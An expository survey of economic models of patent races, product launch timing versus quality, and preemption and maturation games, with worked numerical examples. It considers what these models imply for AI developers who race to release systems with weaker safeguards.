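# Speed and quality in patent races and product development, and what they suggest for models of AI races

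## Patent races, product quality and AI race models

In a patent race, firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes all or most of the prize. Economists began to model such races as games around 1980, mainly to find out whether industries with many firms innovate faster than industries with few. Other economists and management scientists have studied how a firm chooses between launching a product early and launching a better one. Both lines of work bear on whether AI developers who compete to be first will release systems with less testing and weaker safeguards than they would without rivals.

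Models of patent races are simpler than models of product development, and several formal models of AI races build on the patent race. It explains why rivals hurry, but not why they would also do worse work. The explanation for that depends on what a modeller adds.

### The basic race

The standard model comes from Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), and Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), which reformulates Loury's paper. Vickers's *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985) presents the versions side by side in a common notation.

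Several firms want the same invention, and each chooses a level of research effort at the start and keeps to it. That effort determines the firm's hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a hazard rate of x a year has succeeded by year t with probability 1 − e^(−xt), and on average it waits 1/x years. The first firm to succeed receives a prize worth V, and the others receive nothing.

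Each firm's luck is independent of the others', so the rates add up. If X is the sum of all the rates, the expected time to the first success is 1/X, and a firm with rate x has an x/X chance of being first.

If two firms each succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, either firm alone would need two years on average. Together they have a rate of 1 a year, so the expected first success comes after one year, and each firm has an even chance of making it. The chance that somebody has the invention within twelve months rises from 39% to 63%. The first success is expected sooner because two firms are trying, not because either has become faster, and the loser will have spent its money on something that already exists.

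The rival is expensive for the firm that was there first. With a discount rate of r, a firm's expected share of the prize is xV/(r + X), from which it must still subtract its research costs. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a firm with a rate of 0.5 can expect 0.83V when it works alone and 0.45V when it has an equal rival. Each firm counts its own chance of winning and ignores the loss it inflicts on the others. For that reason Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than would be best for society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum, with research that is too fast and takes too few risks. (Risk here means the uncertainty of a research project. It has nothing to do with danger to the public.)

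### What more rivals do to effort and dates

The example fixed each firm's rate at 0.5. In the full models, firms choose their rates, and the choice depends on how they pay for research. In Loury's model, they pay the full cost at the start. Another rival lowers each firm's chance of winning, which makes the outlay less attractive, so each firm does a little less research. Total research still rises, so the invention arrives sooner.

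In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay a running cost until one succeeds. This reverses the effect of rivals on the individual firm, which now tries harder when it has more of them. A firm does best to speed up until the cost of going slightly faster equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race. More rivals reduce the value of still being in the race, so the firm gains more from winning now and speeds up.

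Vickers gives equations for both cases. As a numerical example, suppose the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a rate x costs x²/2, which the firm pays either once or every year.

| Number of firms | Rate of each firm, cost paid at the start | Expected wait | Rate of each firm, cost paid yearly | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 years | 0.70 | 0.72 years |
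| 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 years | 0.81 | 0.41 years |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.59 years | 0.86 | 0.29 years |

Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast, since one cost is a single sum and the other is paid yearly. With yearly payment, each firm's expected total cost falls in this example from 0.16 of the prize with two firms to 0.10 with four, because the race ends sooner. The industry's total spending rises with the number of firms under both arrangements. Real firms have both kinds of cost. Laboratories and equipment are mostly paid for at the start, while researchers' salaries are paid until the race ends.

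In both versions, unlike in an ordinary race, past work does not count. A firm that has searched for five years has the same chance of success next month as a firm that began this morning at the same rate, so nobody can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let the hazard rate grow with experience, so a firm can build a lead. In their model, two firms would both lose money if they researched to the end. If the follower can never overtake, it drops out at once when the leader has even a tiny head start. If the research has two stages and a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader, the follower may stay and compete. Vickers found a similar pattern in races with many stages, where firms try hardest when they are close together.

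### What the patent race leaves out

In all of these models, the innovation is fixed before the race begins. In Loury's model, only the first firm to introduce a given innovation is rewarded, and the reward is constant and known. *The Timing of Innovation*, Reinganum's (1989) survey of the field, describes the approach as one that "posits a particular innovation" and then examines who will introduce it and when. Whichever firm wins has the same invention, worth the same V, so a firm can't win with a worse product and can only finish sooner by spending more.

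These models alone therefore don't support any conclusion about corner-cutting. Dasgupta and Stiglitz can show that research goes too fast, but only in the sense that firms together spend too much to bring the date of invention forward. To conclude that the work is also shoddy, one must assume that a firm can gain speed by sacrificing something other than money, such as quality.

Suppose that one of the two firms in the earlier example, with rates of 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%, could skip some tests and raise its rate to 0.75 at no extra cost, but its product would then earn a smaller prize. Without a rival, the firm gains from skipping the tests only if the prize shrinks by less than about 6%. With a rival whose rate stays at 0.5, it gains as long as the prize shrinks by less than about 18%, so competition roughly triples the loss it will accept for speed.

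In this example, the conclusion that racing lowers quality depends largely on the assumption that skipping tests saves time. If untested parts fail later and the engineers have to redo them, the firm's rate may drop below 0.5, and then it has no reason to skip the tests, with or without a rival. The conclusion depends just as much on the size of the penalty for lower quality. Buyers may take away half the prize if they notice the difference, or nothing if they can't tell. Both the time saved and the size of the penalty have to be estimated from evidence about products, because they can't be learned from a patent race.

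### Quality, safety and who is harmed

In this section, time to market means the time from the start of development to the launch of the product. Quality means how well a product performs for its buyers, and it includes reliability, which is how rarely the product fails. Safety means how unlikely a product is to cause serious harm to its buyers or to other people.

The usage in AI is close to this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call an AI system reliable if it consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for, and safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, through malfunction or malicious misuse. Reliability and safety need separate words because a reliable system can still be misused. A program that writes working malware whenever a criminal asks for it is reliable but unsafe. An unreliable product can also be safe,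 as a lamp that burns out after a month usually is.

The same glossary describes a race to the bottom as competition that drives actors to gradually reduce "safety precautions, quality standards, or oversight". That grouping is fine for many purposes, but a firm has different reasons to care about each item. When a car won't start, the owner complains, the maker repairs it under warranty, and the next buyer may choose another brand. Much of the harm falls back on the firm, and that part is its internalised cost. When the brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian, the cost to the maker depends on courts, insurers and regulators. External harm is the part that the firm does not pay for and that falls on people other than the firm and its customers.

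In the example with the skipped tests, the 18% covers only losses that the firm itself bears. A defect could do damage worth several times the prize without changing the firm's calculation, if outsiders bore all of it. Some harms, such as deaths, also can't be undone by any later payment or repair. Evidence that firms correct defects after launch is reassuring about harms that can be repaired, but it has little bearing on those that can't.

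### The performance function

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known paper linking patent races to AI. It came out in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a team can gain speed by skimping on precautions. If the winner's safety level is s, a number between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

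The rule "capability minus safety" is an example of a performance function, the formula in a race model that turns a competitor's effort and safety choices into its speed or its chance of winning. The performance function in Loury's model converts effort into a hazard rate and does not include safety. Contest theory uses a closely related formula, in which a firm's chance of winning is its share of total effort. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that a patent race becomes a contest of this kind when the hazard rate is proportional to effort and firms are very patient.

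Treating safety as a subtraction from speed is a strong assumption. It means that every unit of safety slows a team by one unit, and that testing never saves time by catching a mistake early. It also leaves out customers who might refuse an unsafe system. AI race models from 2026, including *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, use other rules, such as a limited budget that a firm divides between speed and safety. The literature on product development is useful here because it contains several performance functions, some of them supported by data.

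### Four questions to ask of a model

Models of product development disagree about whether competition harms quality, often because they describe different situations. Four questions distinguish most of them.

Whether racing lowers quality depends on how quality is produced. Quality may depend on calendar time. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies scientists racing to publish and assumes that a project gets better the longer it matures, so in its model hurrying necessarily lowers quality. But a firm might instead improve quality by spending more money, adding testers or using better tools, and then a rival's presence need not reduce it. A way of working that finds faults early could even improve both speed and quality.

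The later buyers can detect a flaw, the less it reduces the prize at launch. Buyers can check a laptop's weight in the shop, but they learn how long its battery lasts only after a year or two, and they may learn of a rare fire hazard only from the news. What rivals can see of each other also affects the race. In *Optimal Sequential Contests*, total investment in research rises when firms learn what others have already invested. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a delay in observing a rival can let a follower catch up before the leader responds.

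In the basic patent race a latecomer can't profit, which is much of the reason firms hurry. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, gave firms that succeed second a smaller reward for imitation and found that raising this reward slows everyone's research. Extra rivals made each firm work harder when patents were perfect, but could make it work less hard when imitation was rewarded. Firms still did research even when the imitator's reward equalled the winner's, because no firm could count on a rival to succeed. In this model, however, imitators copy the invention immediately and for free. A firm that can launch something better by arriving later has a stronger reason to wait. Timing games, in which firms choose when to launch, cover that case.

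When a product fails, the loss can fall on the firm, through refunds and lost sales, on its customers, or on people who never bought anything. Results about quality carry over to safety only to the extent that whoever chose to hurry bears the harm from an accident. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the one that caused it, so even a reckless winner has some reason to be careful. The teams give no weight to harm to people outside the race.

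## How one firm trades launch date against product quality

In a product market, buyers penalize a firm for launching something worse, whereas a patent race has no such penalty because every firm is after the same fixed invention. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, built what they believed was the first mathematical model of the choice between an early launch and a better product.

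Cohen and colleagues model a single decision-maker. A rival product is on sale, but it never improves and its maker never reacts, so there is no race. This lets us study the ordinary cost of waiting separately from the fear of being beaten. Launch date and quality both matter for profit. Cohen and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which companies lost 33% of after-tax profit by shipping six months late, but only 3.5% by overspending on development by half. They also cite a study of 330 electronics products in which performance and value to customers significantly affected profits.

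### The model

The firm has a sales window of length T, which opens when development starts, so each month of development leaves one month less to sell the new product. When the window closes, the product is obsolete and earns nothing, as tends to happen with software and consumer electronics.

Development has two stages. The design stage runs from the first concept to engineering analysis, and the process stage covers production planning, prototypes and testing. Quality rises at a steady rate in each stage, q₁ a year in design and q₂ a year in process. If the firm's existing product has quality Q₀, and the firm spends t₁ years on design and t₂ years on process, the quality at launch is

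Q = Q₀ + q₁t₁ + q₂t₂

and the launch date is t = t₁ + t₂.

Buyers choose between this product and the rival's, which has quality C. The firm's share of sales is Q/(Q + C), so two equally good products split the market, and a product twice as good as its rival gets two thirds. Until the launch, the firm goes on selling its old product, which the new one then replaces completely. The firm picks t₁ and t₂ to maximise

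Profit = M·r₀·t·Q₀/(Q₀ + C) + M·r·(T − t)·Q/(Q + C) − wages

M is the number of units all firms together sell in a year, and r₀ and r are the firm's profit per unit on the old and the new product. The first term is what the old product earns before the launch, and the second is what the new one earns afterwards. The wages are the development team's.

The size of the team is fixed, so the firm can't speed up development by hiring. Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that large teams are slow to coordinate. IBM developed its successful 1991 laptop with nineteen people, about a tenth of its usual number.

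Because the model adds quality across the stages, the firm should give as much time as it can to whichever stage improves the product faster, and the minimum to the other. A firm with excellent designers would therefore do as little prototype testing as possible. Adding quality this way is reasonable if a better screen can make up for a weaker battery, but much less reasonable for a fault that stops the product from working, since good design elsewhere doesn't compensate for that. Cohen and colleagues think the assumption suits products that divide into modules and teams that coordinate well.

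### A worked example

Suppose the firm has no old product, wages are negligible, there is only one stage, and M and r both equal 1. Quality at launch is then qt, and profit is (T − t) × qt/(qt + C). With a four-year window, a rival of quality 1 and an improvement rate of 1 a year, the launch date affects profit as follows.

| Launch after | Quality | Share of sales | Years of sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
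| 0.5 years | 0.50 | 33% | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| 1.24 years | 1.24 | 55% | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 67% | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 years | 3.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives a best launch date of t = (√(C² + qCT) − C)/q, which here is √5 − 1, or 1.24 years. Until then, the sales the firm gains from another month's improvement are worth more than the month of sales it gives up, and after that they are worth less.

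If the team becomes twice as fast, the firm uses most of the gain to improve quality, which rises by 62% to 2.0. The best launch time falls by only 19%, to 1.0 years.

When the window is halved to two years, the firm launches at 0.73 years, and its product is now worse than the rival's. This cuts development time by about 41%, less than the 50% cut in the window. In Cohen and colleagues' own example, halving the window from 10 to 5 moves the launch from 3.7 to 2.1.

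The rival's quality matters less. Halving it moves the launch from 1.24 to 1.0 years. *Time-to-Market and Product Performance Tradeoff Revisited* (Yassine and Souweid, 2021) also multiplies market share by the remaining window, and halving the rival's quality changed its best development times by less than 10%. In these models, then, a rival would put more pressure on the firm by shortening the firm's window than by having a somewhat worse or better product. A firm that expects a competitor to capture the whole market in two years is in much the same position as one with a two-year window, so shortening the window is one way to bring the pressure of a patent race into the model.

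### Faster teams and stronger rivals

In the example so far, a faster team always launches sooner, but Cohen and colleagues found that this need not happen when development costs money. Suppose the team's wages are 0.1 a year, a tenth of what the whole market would earn the firm. With the four-year window and a rival of quality 1, the best choices are these.

| Improvement per year | Best launch | Quality at launch |
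|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 years | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 years | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.13 years | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.51 years | 5.1 |

A faster team always produces a better product, but as the team's speed increases, the launch date first moves later and then earlier. A very slow team adds so little in a month that its work soon stops being worth its wages, and the firm launches what it has. With a faster team, more months of development are worth paying for, so the firm launches later. A very fast team soon gets the product far ahead of the rival's, and the firm then does better to start selling because further improvement wins few extra buyers. A team that improves the product by less than 0.025 a year isn't worth employing at all. Cohen and colleagues derive a general formula for this minimum speed and find that the minimum is higher when the window is shorter.

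The table also shows how the rival's quality affects the launch date, because the date depends on the team's speed and the rival's quality only through their ratio. If the team's speed stays at 1 and the rival's quality is 0.1, 1, 5 or 20, the best launch comes after 0.51, 1.13, 1.40 or 0.89 years. The firm waits longest against a rival of intermediate strength, because a modest product already wins most of the buyers against a weak rival, and another month's work against a very strong one wins too few buyers to cover the wages.

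So over much of the range, a stronger rival makes the firm launch later with a better product. A rival had the opposite effect in the patent race with skipped tests because it could take the whole prize by finishing first, whereas here it can win buyers only by offering a better product. The result for very weak rivals is somewhat suspect, though, because buyers in this model have to buy something. A firm with almost no competition therefore sells to nearly everyone, however bad its product is.

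Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations in which the rival's product arrives partway through the window. If it arrived before the firm's planned launch, the firm kept its date. If it arrived shortly after that date, the firm waited and launched at the same time as the rival, with a better product. Only a very late arrival made the firm launch earlier than it would have against a rival present from the start.

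### Old products and break-even targets

A firm that still earns money from an old product should wait longer to launch a new one. If the firm in the example without wages starts from an old design of quality 1 but earns nothing from it, it should launch the new one after 0.45 years, with quality 1.45. If the old product is on sale at the same profit per unit as the new one, the firm should wait 1.46 years and launch with quality 2.46. Cohen and colleagues show that replacing an old product always delays the launch in their model, and that the delay grows with the old product's quality.

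A newcomer with nothing on sale therefore has more reason to hurry than an established firm. Some evidence from American LED light bulbs between 2010 and 2017 points the same way. *Move Fast and Break Things?* (2023) found that incumbents with well-known brands won more market acceptance by slowing their product updates. Reputation may explain this better than earnings from old products do.

Firms can also launch too early because of how they measure success. Hewlett-Packard had a programme to halve break-even time, the time from the start of a project until its revenue has repaid the investment. One pocket calculator took 32 months to break even. Cohen and colleagues prove that a firm which minimises break-even time launches before the most profitable date.

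If the firm in the example pays a single fixed cost of 0.2 instead of wages, it breaks even soonest, after 1.09 years, by launching at 0.45 years. The most profitable launch is still at 1.24 years, with break-even at 1.60 years. Aiming for the earliest break-even cuts the firm's profit by about a third, from 1.33 to 0.90, and lowers product quality from 1.24 to 0.45. A better product earns much of its extra money after break-even, and the break-even date doesn't reflect those earnings.

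Other targets have similar effects. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho found in *An Analysis of Several New Product Performance Metrics* (2000) that an overambitious launch date leads a firm to use too many resources and still make a worse product. A target for development cost can also lead to a premature launch. An overambitious quality target delays the launch, and the firm misses its window of opportunity. The paper first derives these results for a monopolist, so the effects can occur without a rival.

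### When the firm can pay for speed

Bayus (1997), in *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs*, dropped the assumption of a fixed team. In this model, a firm can speed up development by spending more, and it chooses its launch date and product performance together.

Bayus first considered a firm trying to catch up with a competitor that has just launched. The firm should launch a low-performance product quickly when the window of opportunity is short, the competitor is weak and development is expensive. When sales are high and development costs are relatively flat, it should launch a high-performance product quickly. The result about weak competitors agrees with Cohen and colleagues, since in both models a firm competing against a poor product doesn't need a very good one.

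The other case is a firm trying to launch before its competitor. Being first with a high-performance product is worthwhile when the window is long, sales are high and development costs are relatively flat, because the firm can then earn enough to cover the expense of hurrying. Being first with a low-performance product was never the best choice in any of the cases Bayus examined. If that held generally, a firm that rushed out a poor product to be first would be making a mistake and would tend to lose out to competitors. But Bayus tested particular market and cost conditions, and the result could differ in a market where the first firm locks in its customers.

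Some firms launched early with weak products. *Too Little, Too Early* (Jain, Bayus and Rao, 1997) studies one such industry, personal digital assistants, which were pocket computers for addresses, appointments and notes. The paper draws on a case study of the first competitors to build a model of two firms that each choose a launch date and a performance level. In the model, a better development process or a higher estimate of the market's size leads a firm to enter first. Its product's performance depends on how strongly demand responds to performance.

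Jain and colleagues concluded that Apple's Newton, which went on sale in 1993, was "too little, too early". The result about market estimates suggests how a firm could make that mistake without being reckless. If the most optimistic firm goes first, the pioneer will often have overestimated demand. This evidence is fairly thin, because Jain and colleagues applied their model to the same industry they drew it from. The explanation fits the Newton, but that doesn't show how often early entrants go wrong in this way.

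### What buyers can see

Cohen and colleagues restrict their model to markets where customers "understand and respond to product performance improvements". Most of the results above depend on this restriction. If buyers could not see quality, the firm's share would be the same whatever it launched. Longer development would only reduce its sales, so it would launch as soon as it had anything to sell, with or without a rival.

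More often, buyers can judge a product's features but not its reliability when they buy it. Suppose design work adds only features and testing adds only reliability. Testing then doesn't increase sales, so a firm that follows the model will spend the minimum time on it.

General Electric's refrigerators had a flaw that buyers could hardly have noticed in the shop. The company had designed a new rotary compressor that was cheaper to make than a Japanese one. According to Magaziner and Patinkin (1989), writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, nobody had ever mass-produced a product to the extreme tolerances it required. The compressor failed in customers' homes, and General Electric had to recall and fix more than a million refrigerators. Cohen and colleagues cite the launch as one that people later judged premature.

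Their profit formula has no term for repairs, so the company could not have used it to foresee the problem, but such a term is simple to add. In the four-year example without wages, an extra month of testing that leaves sales per month unchanged costs the firm about 3% of its profit. The firm will test for that month if it expects to save more than this in repairs, refunds and lost later sales.

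## Early low-quality entry and late high-quality entry

The rival in Cohen and colleagues' model never reacts. When two firms develop similar products at the same time, however, each has to reckon with the other's date. Economists have found two typical outcomes. In a preemption equilibrium, each firm launches earlier than it would like, because otherwise the rival would launch first. In a maturation equilibrium, one firm launches early with a low-quality product, and the other profits by waiting and launching something better. (An equilibrium is a set of plans that no firm can improve on by changing its own plan alone.)

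### Preemption when the technology stays the same

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. The technology never improves, but adopting it becomes cheaper over time, so firms still have a reason to wait.

Suppose two firms each earn 3 a year with the old technology. If only one firm has the new technology, it earns 9 and its rival earns 1, and once both have it, each earns 4. Adoption costs 100 at the start, and the cost falls continuously at 10% a year. The discount rate is also 10%, so waiting another year saves a firm about a fifth of the cost, half through the lower price and half through interest. The second firm to adopt raises its earnings by 3 a year, from 1 to 4, and it waits until the cost has fallen to 15, which takes 19 years. The first raises its earnings by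 6 a year, from 3 to 9, and would like to adopt after 12 years, when the cost is 30.

If the firms could bind themselves to these dates, the first would earn 31.5 in present value and the second 26.25. But the second firm would rather adopt just before year 12 and take the better position. The first can prevent this only by adopting earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date at which adopting first earns more than adopting second. The first adoption therefore happens after 4.3 years, when adoption costs 65 and being first is worth exactly as much as being second. Each firm then earns 19.25, less than the 30 it would have earned if nobody had invented the technology.

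Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the threat of preemption equalises profits in this way with two firms, but not generally with more. They also found an exception, in which both firms can wait and adopt together much later if the gain from preemption is small enough. In the example, if a sole adopter earned 7.5 a year instead of 9, both firms waiting 30 years would also be an equilibrium.

The argument requires that firms can see each other move and can change their own dates. Some firms do fix dates in advance, for instance when they book crews and parts for a maintenance shutdown (Stańczak and Struski 2026, *A Reverse War of Attrition*), but a product launch is usually easier to bring forward. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002), a survey of the field, reports some direct evidence of preemption from a study of American daily newspapers that could switch to offset presses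 between 1964 and 1967. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press.

### When the product improves with time

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a latecomer gets the same technology at a lower cost. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini 1993; journal version 1995) covers the case where the latecomer gets a better technology.

In their model, a breakthrough has already happened and both firms can develop it. Quality rises by one unit per unit of time, so a product launched at time x has quality x. Each firm launches once and can't change its product afterwards. Until the second launch, the leader has the market to itself and earns more the better its product is. After that, each firm's profit depends only on the gap between the two qualities.

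The follower's decision is the easier one. A longer delay gives it a bigger lead in quality but postpones its income, so its profit is highest at some particular lag. Because only the gap between the two launches matters to this trade-off, the best lag is the same whenever the leader launches. A later first launch therefore pushes all of the follower's income further into the future, and the follower's lifetime profit, F(x), falls steadily with the leader's launch date x.

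The leader's lifetime profit, L(x), is the sum of a monopoly profit during the lag and a smaller profit as the low-quality seller afterwards. If the leader launches at once, it has almost nothing to sell, and if it waits very long, discounting cancels the gains. L(x) therefore rises to a peak and then falls.

At early dates, F(x) is above L(x) and each firm would rather be second, but after the two curves cross, each would rather be first. The outcome depends on whether the curves cross before or after the peak of L.

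If the peak comes first, one firm can safely launch at the peak, its preferred date. Its rival doesn't want to launch earlier, because the follower still earns more at that point. The rival waits out its best lag and launches a better product. In this outcome, called maturation, the leader loses nothing through fear that its rival will launch first.

If the leader's and follower's payoffs cross before the peak, neither firm can safely wait for the peak, because the leader would by then earn more than the follower. Each firm would try to launch slightly before the other. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, this moves the first launch earlier, to the crossing, where the leader and follower earn the same. The follower's lag is unchanged, so it also launches earlier, and both products are worse than if the leader had waited for the peak.

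### Buyers with different tastes

Dutta and colleagues illustrate this with buyers who care about quality to different degrees. A buyer with taste m values a product of quality x at mx, and tastes are spread evenly between a and b. Let b be 1 and the discount rate also 1. (At a discount rate of 10% a year, one unit of time is ten years.)

A monopolist charges x/2, sells to the half of the range with tastes above 1/2, and earns x/4. When both firms are selling, the better product earns (2 − a)²/9 times the quality gap, and the worse one earns (1 − 2a)²/9 times the gap. Both firms gain from a wider gap, because buyers then sort themselves by taste and the firms compete less on price. The follower's best lag is 1, which gives

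F(x) = e^(−x) × e^(−1) × (2 − a)²/9

L(x) = e^(−x) × [(1 − e^(−1)) × x/4 + e^(−1) × (1 − 2a)²/9]

The table gives the profits for two ranges of taste, with launch dates rounded.

| First launch at | Leader, a = 0 | Follower, a = 0 | Leader, a = 0.25 | Follower, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0727 | 0.0992 | 0.0541 | 0.0759 |
| 0.73 | 0.0753 | 0.0790 | 0.0605 | 0.0605 |
| 0.74 | 0.0753 | 0.0779 | 0.0607 | 0.0596 |
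| 0.78 | 0.0753 | 0.0753 | 0.0611 | 0.0576 |
| 0.94 | 0.0741 | 0.0642 | 0.0620 | 0.0491 |

With a = 0, some buyers hardly care about quality. The leader's profit peaks at 0.74, before the curves cross at 0.78, so the result is maturation. The first firm launches at 0.74 and earns 0.075, while the second launches at 1.74 and earns 0.078. With a = 0.25, the curves cross at 0.73, before the leader's profit peaks at 0.94. Preemption brings the first launch forward to 0.73, which lowers the first product's quality by about 22% but reduces the leader's profit by only 2.5%.

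The first product has almost the same quality in both cases, so an outsider who sees a firm launch something mediocre can't tell from this alone whether fear of a rival drove it. A firm with no rival would wait until 1, so even under maturation the first product is about a quarter worse than a monopolist's. The leader launches earlier than a monopolist because it keeps earning money after the follower arrives. This income doesn't depend on the leader's own quality, because the follower always leaves the same gap, so waiting only postpones it.

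Dutta and colleagues conclude that maturation requires sufficiently diverse buyers. In their example, the keenest buyer must value quality at least about thirty times as much as the least keen (a must be less than about 3.4% of b).

The case a = 0 has another problem, because the duopoly formulas assume that everyone buys from one of the two firms. After the second launch, the first firm charges 0.33 and sells to buyers with tastes below 1/3, but none of them values a product of quality 0.74 at more than 0.25, so they would all do better to buy nothing. (With a = 0.25, every buyer is willing to buy.) If buyers can refuse, both firms earn less once they compete, while the leader's monopoly profit stays the same, so being first becomes relatively more attractive. With a = 0, the curves then cross at about 0.71 while the leader would prefer 0.96, so the firms race after all.

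### When research is expensive

Hoppe-Wewetzer (the Hoppe of the 2002 survey) and Lehmann-Grube (2001), in *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, found that this is a general result. The firms always race to be first if buyers can decline to buy and quality improves at no cost. Maturation returns when research is expensive enough.

In their version, a firm pays for research at a rate proportional to the quality it has reached, until it launches. It helps to compare this cost with what a monopolist would earn from the current version of the product. For a = 0 and a discount rate of 1, the outcomes are roughly as follows.

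| Research cost, relative to a monopolist's earnings | First launch | Second launch | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 1.57 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 40% | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 200% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

At 20% the firms still race, but they stop racing somewhere between 20% and 40%. Expensive research favors the follower, even though the follower pays for it longer, because it makes both firms stop research early. This shortens the leader's time alone on the market from 0.86 to 0.25. The long period of competition that follows then matters more, and in that period the better product earns several times as much as the worse one. Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube found that the second mover's advantage keeps growing as research becomes more costly.

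A game that favours the second mover doesn't necessarily give buyers better products. In the last row, the second product is three times as good as the first, but it is worse than either product in the first row. Firms that no longer race have one less reason to choose low quality, but the cost of research gives them another.

Whether the second mover has the advantage also depends on what firms improve by waiting. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), in *Innovation timing games*, compared new products with new production processes, which make an existing product cheaper to produce. They found that the second mover had the advantage in products only when research costs were high, but had it in processes whatever the research costs.

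### Who goes first

Under maturation, each firm would rather be second, and if the firms are identical, the theory can't predict which will enter first. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, found that both firms may wait in the hope of entering second, so that the first product arrives too late. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which waiting is costly but the firm that waits longer gets the better position.

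In the original example with a = 0, waiting until 0.78 would reduce the leader's profit by less than 0.1%, while becoming the follower would raise it by about 3%, so it is hard to see why either firm would willingly enter first at 0.74. The delay can't last long in this case, though, because after 0.78 both firms want to be first.

An incumbent still earns money from an older product, so it has more reason than a newcomer to wait. Dutta and colleagues argue that this preference for waiting can force it to launch first. A newcomer that planned to lead would want to launch earlier than an incumbent that planned to lead. If the newcomer lets its own best date for leading pass, the incumbent must therefore conclude that the newcomer intends to follow. The incumbent can't signal the same intention by waiting, because everybody expects it to be slow anyway.

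The argument is clever, but it works only if the old product's profits are below a critical level. When a = 0, that level is about 3% of what the new product earns while it is alone on the market. Above that level, the newcomer leads and the incumbent follows, which fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that a firm with a profitable old product should launch later.

### What a late entrant needs

A latecomer can profit from a better product only if buyers are still free to choose it. In the original example with a = 0, the follower's advantage is so small that losing a little over 3% of its profit to customers' loyalty to the first brand would turn maturation into a race. If the first firm could lock in the whole market, for instance with a broad patent, the follower would earn nothing, and leading would be better than following at every date. The firms would then launch immediately, with a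 product of zero quality. Real buyers would refuse such a product, so the firms would presumably wait until they reached the lowest quality buyers accept.

*Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) studies a milder form of lock-in, in which buyers become harder to win over the longer they have used the first product. In its example, the firms again race until entering first and entering second are equally profitable.

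Late entrants often succeed. Hoppe's survey describes work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which later entrants were on average more successful than pioneers and almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies had mostly left out failed pioneers, which made being first look better than it was. The survey also cites a study of 13 drug brands in two categories, where second movers could overtake pioneers through innovation. These results show that late entrants can often sell their products, but not that early entrants launched poor products on purpose.

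Buyers also have to differ in how much they care about quality. If they all care equally, nobody will buy the worse product at a price that earns its maker a profit. This is why the firm with the higher quality captures the whole market in *Quality Competition in a Winner-Take-All Market* (Riordan 2006). If every buyer has a taste of 1, the leader earns x while alone and nothing afterwards, so it would like to wait until 1. But the curves cross at 0.58, and preemption lowers the quality of the first product by 42%. The follower still launches something better later, but it earns no more than the leader did. A late high-quality launch therefore doesn't by itself show that the firms avoided a race.

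The results also depend heavily on the assumption that each firm launches only once. Dutta and colleagues say that their results hold even if a product keeps improving after launch, as long as it improves faster in the laboratory than on the market. If it improved equally fast in both places, a firm would give up nothing by launching early. *Vertical differentiation, product innovation, and dynamic competition* lets two firms innovate repeatedly. In one of its equilibria, only one firm keeps improving its product, and the other can earn more. In another, the firm that is behind leaps ahead of its rival. Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2026), in *General timing games with multiple players*, showed that preemption and an advantage for later movers both remain possible when there are more than two firms and the firms differ from one another. All of these models also assume that firms can see when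 a rival has launched, so races with hidden progress need separate treatment.

### When the first product fails

In the models discussed so far, the first product may be poor, but it does not damage the market, and its failure can even help the second firm. In a model that Hoppe describes in the survey, nobody knows whether a new technology is profitable until one firm adopts it, and the other firm learns by observing the result. The firms race to adopt if success is likely, but each prefers the other to try first if success is unlikely enough. A small fall in the chance of success can therefore make both firms better off by ending the race.

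This benefit depends on the follower still having a market to enter. Suppose, in the original example with a = 0, there is a 20% chance that the first product will have ruined the market by the time the follower is ready. A scandal might have put buyers off the whole category, or a regulator might have banned it. The leader still collects its monopoly profit before the collapse, while the follower may get nothing. Waiting therefore becomes less attractive, and the first launch moves earlier, from 0.74 to 0.62, which makes the first product worse.

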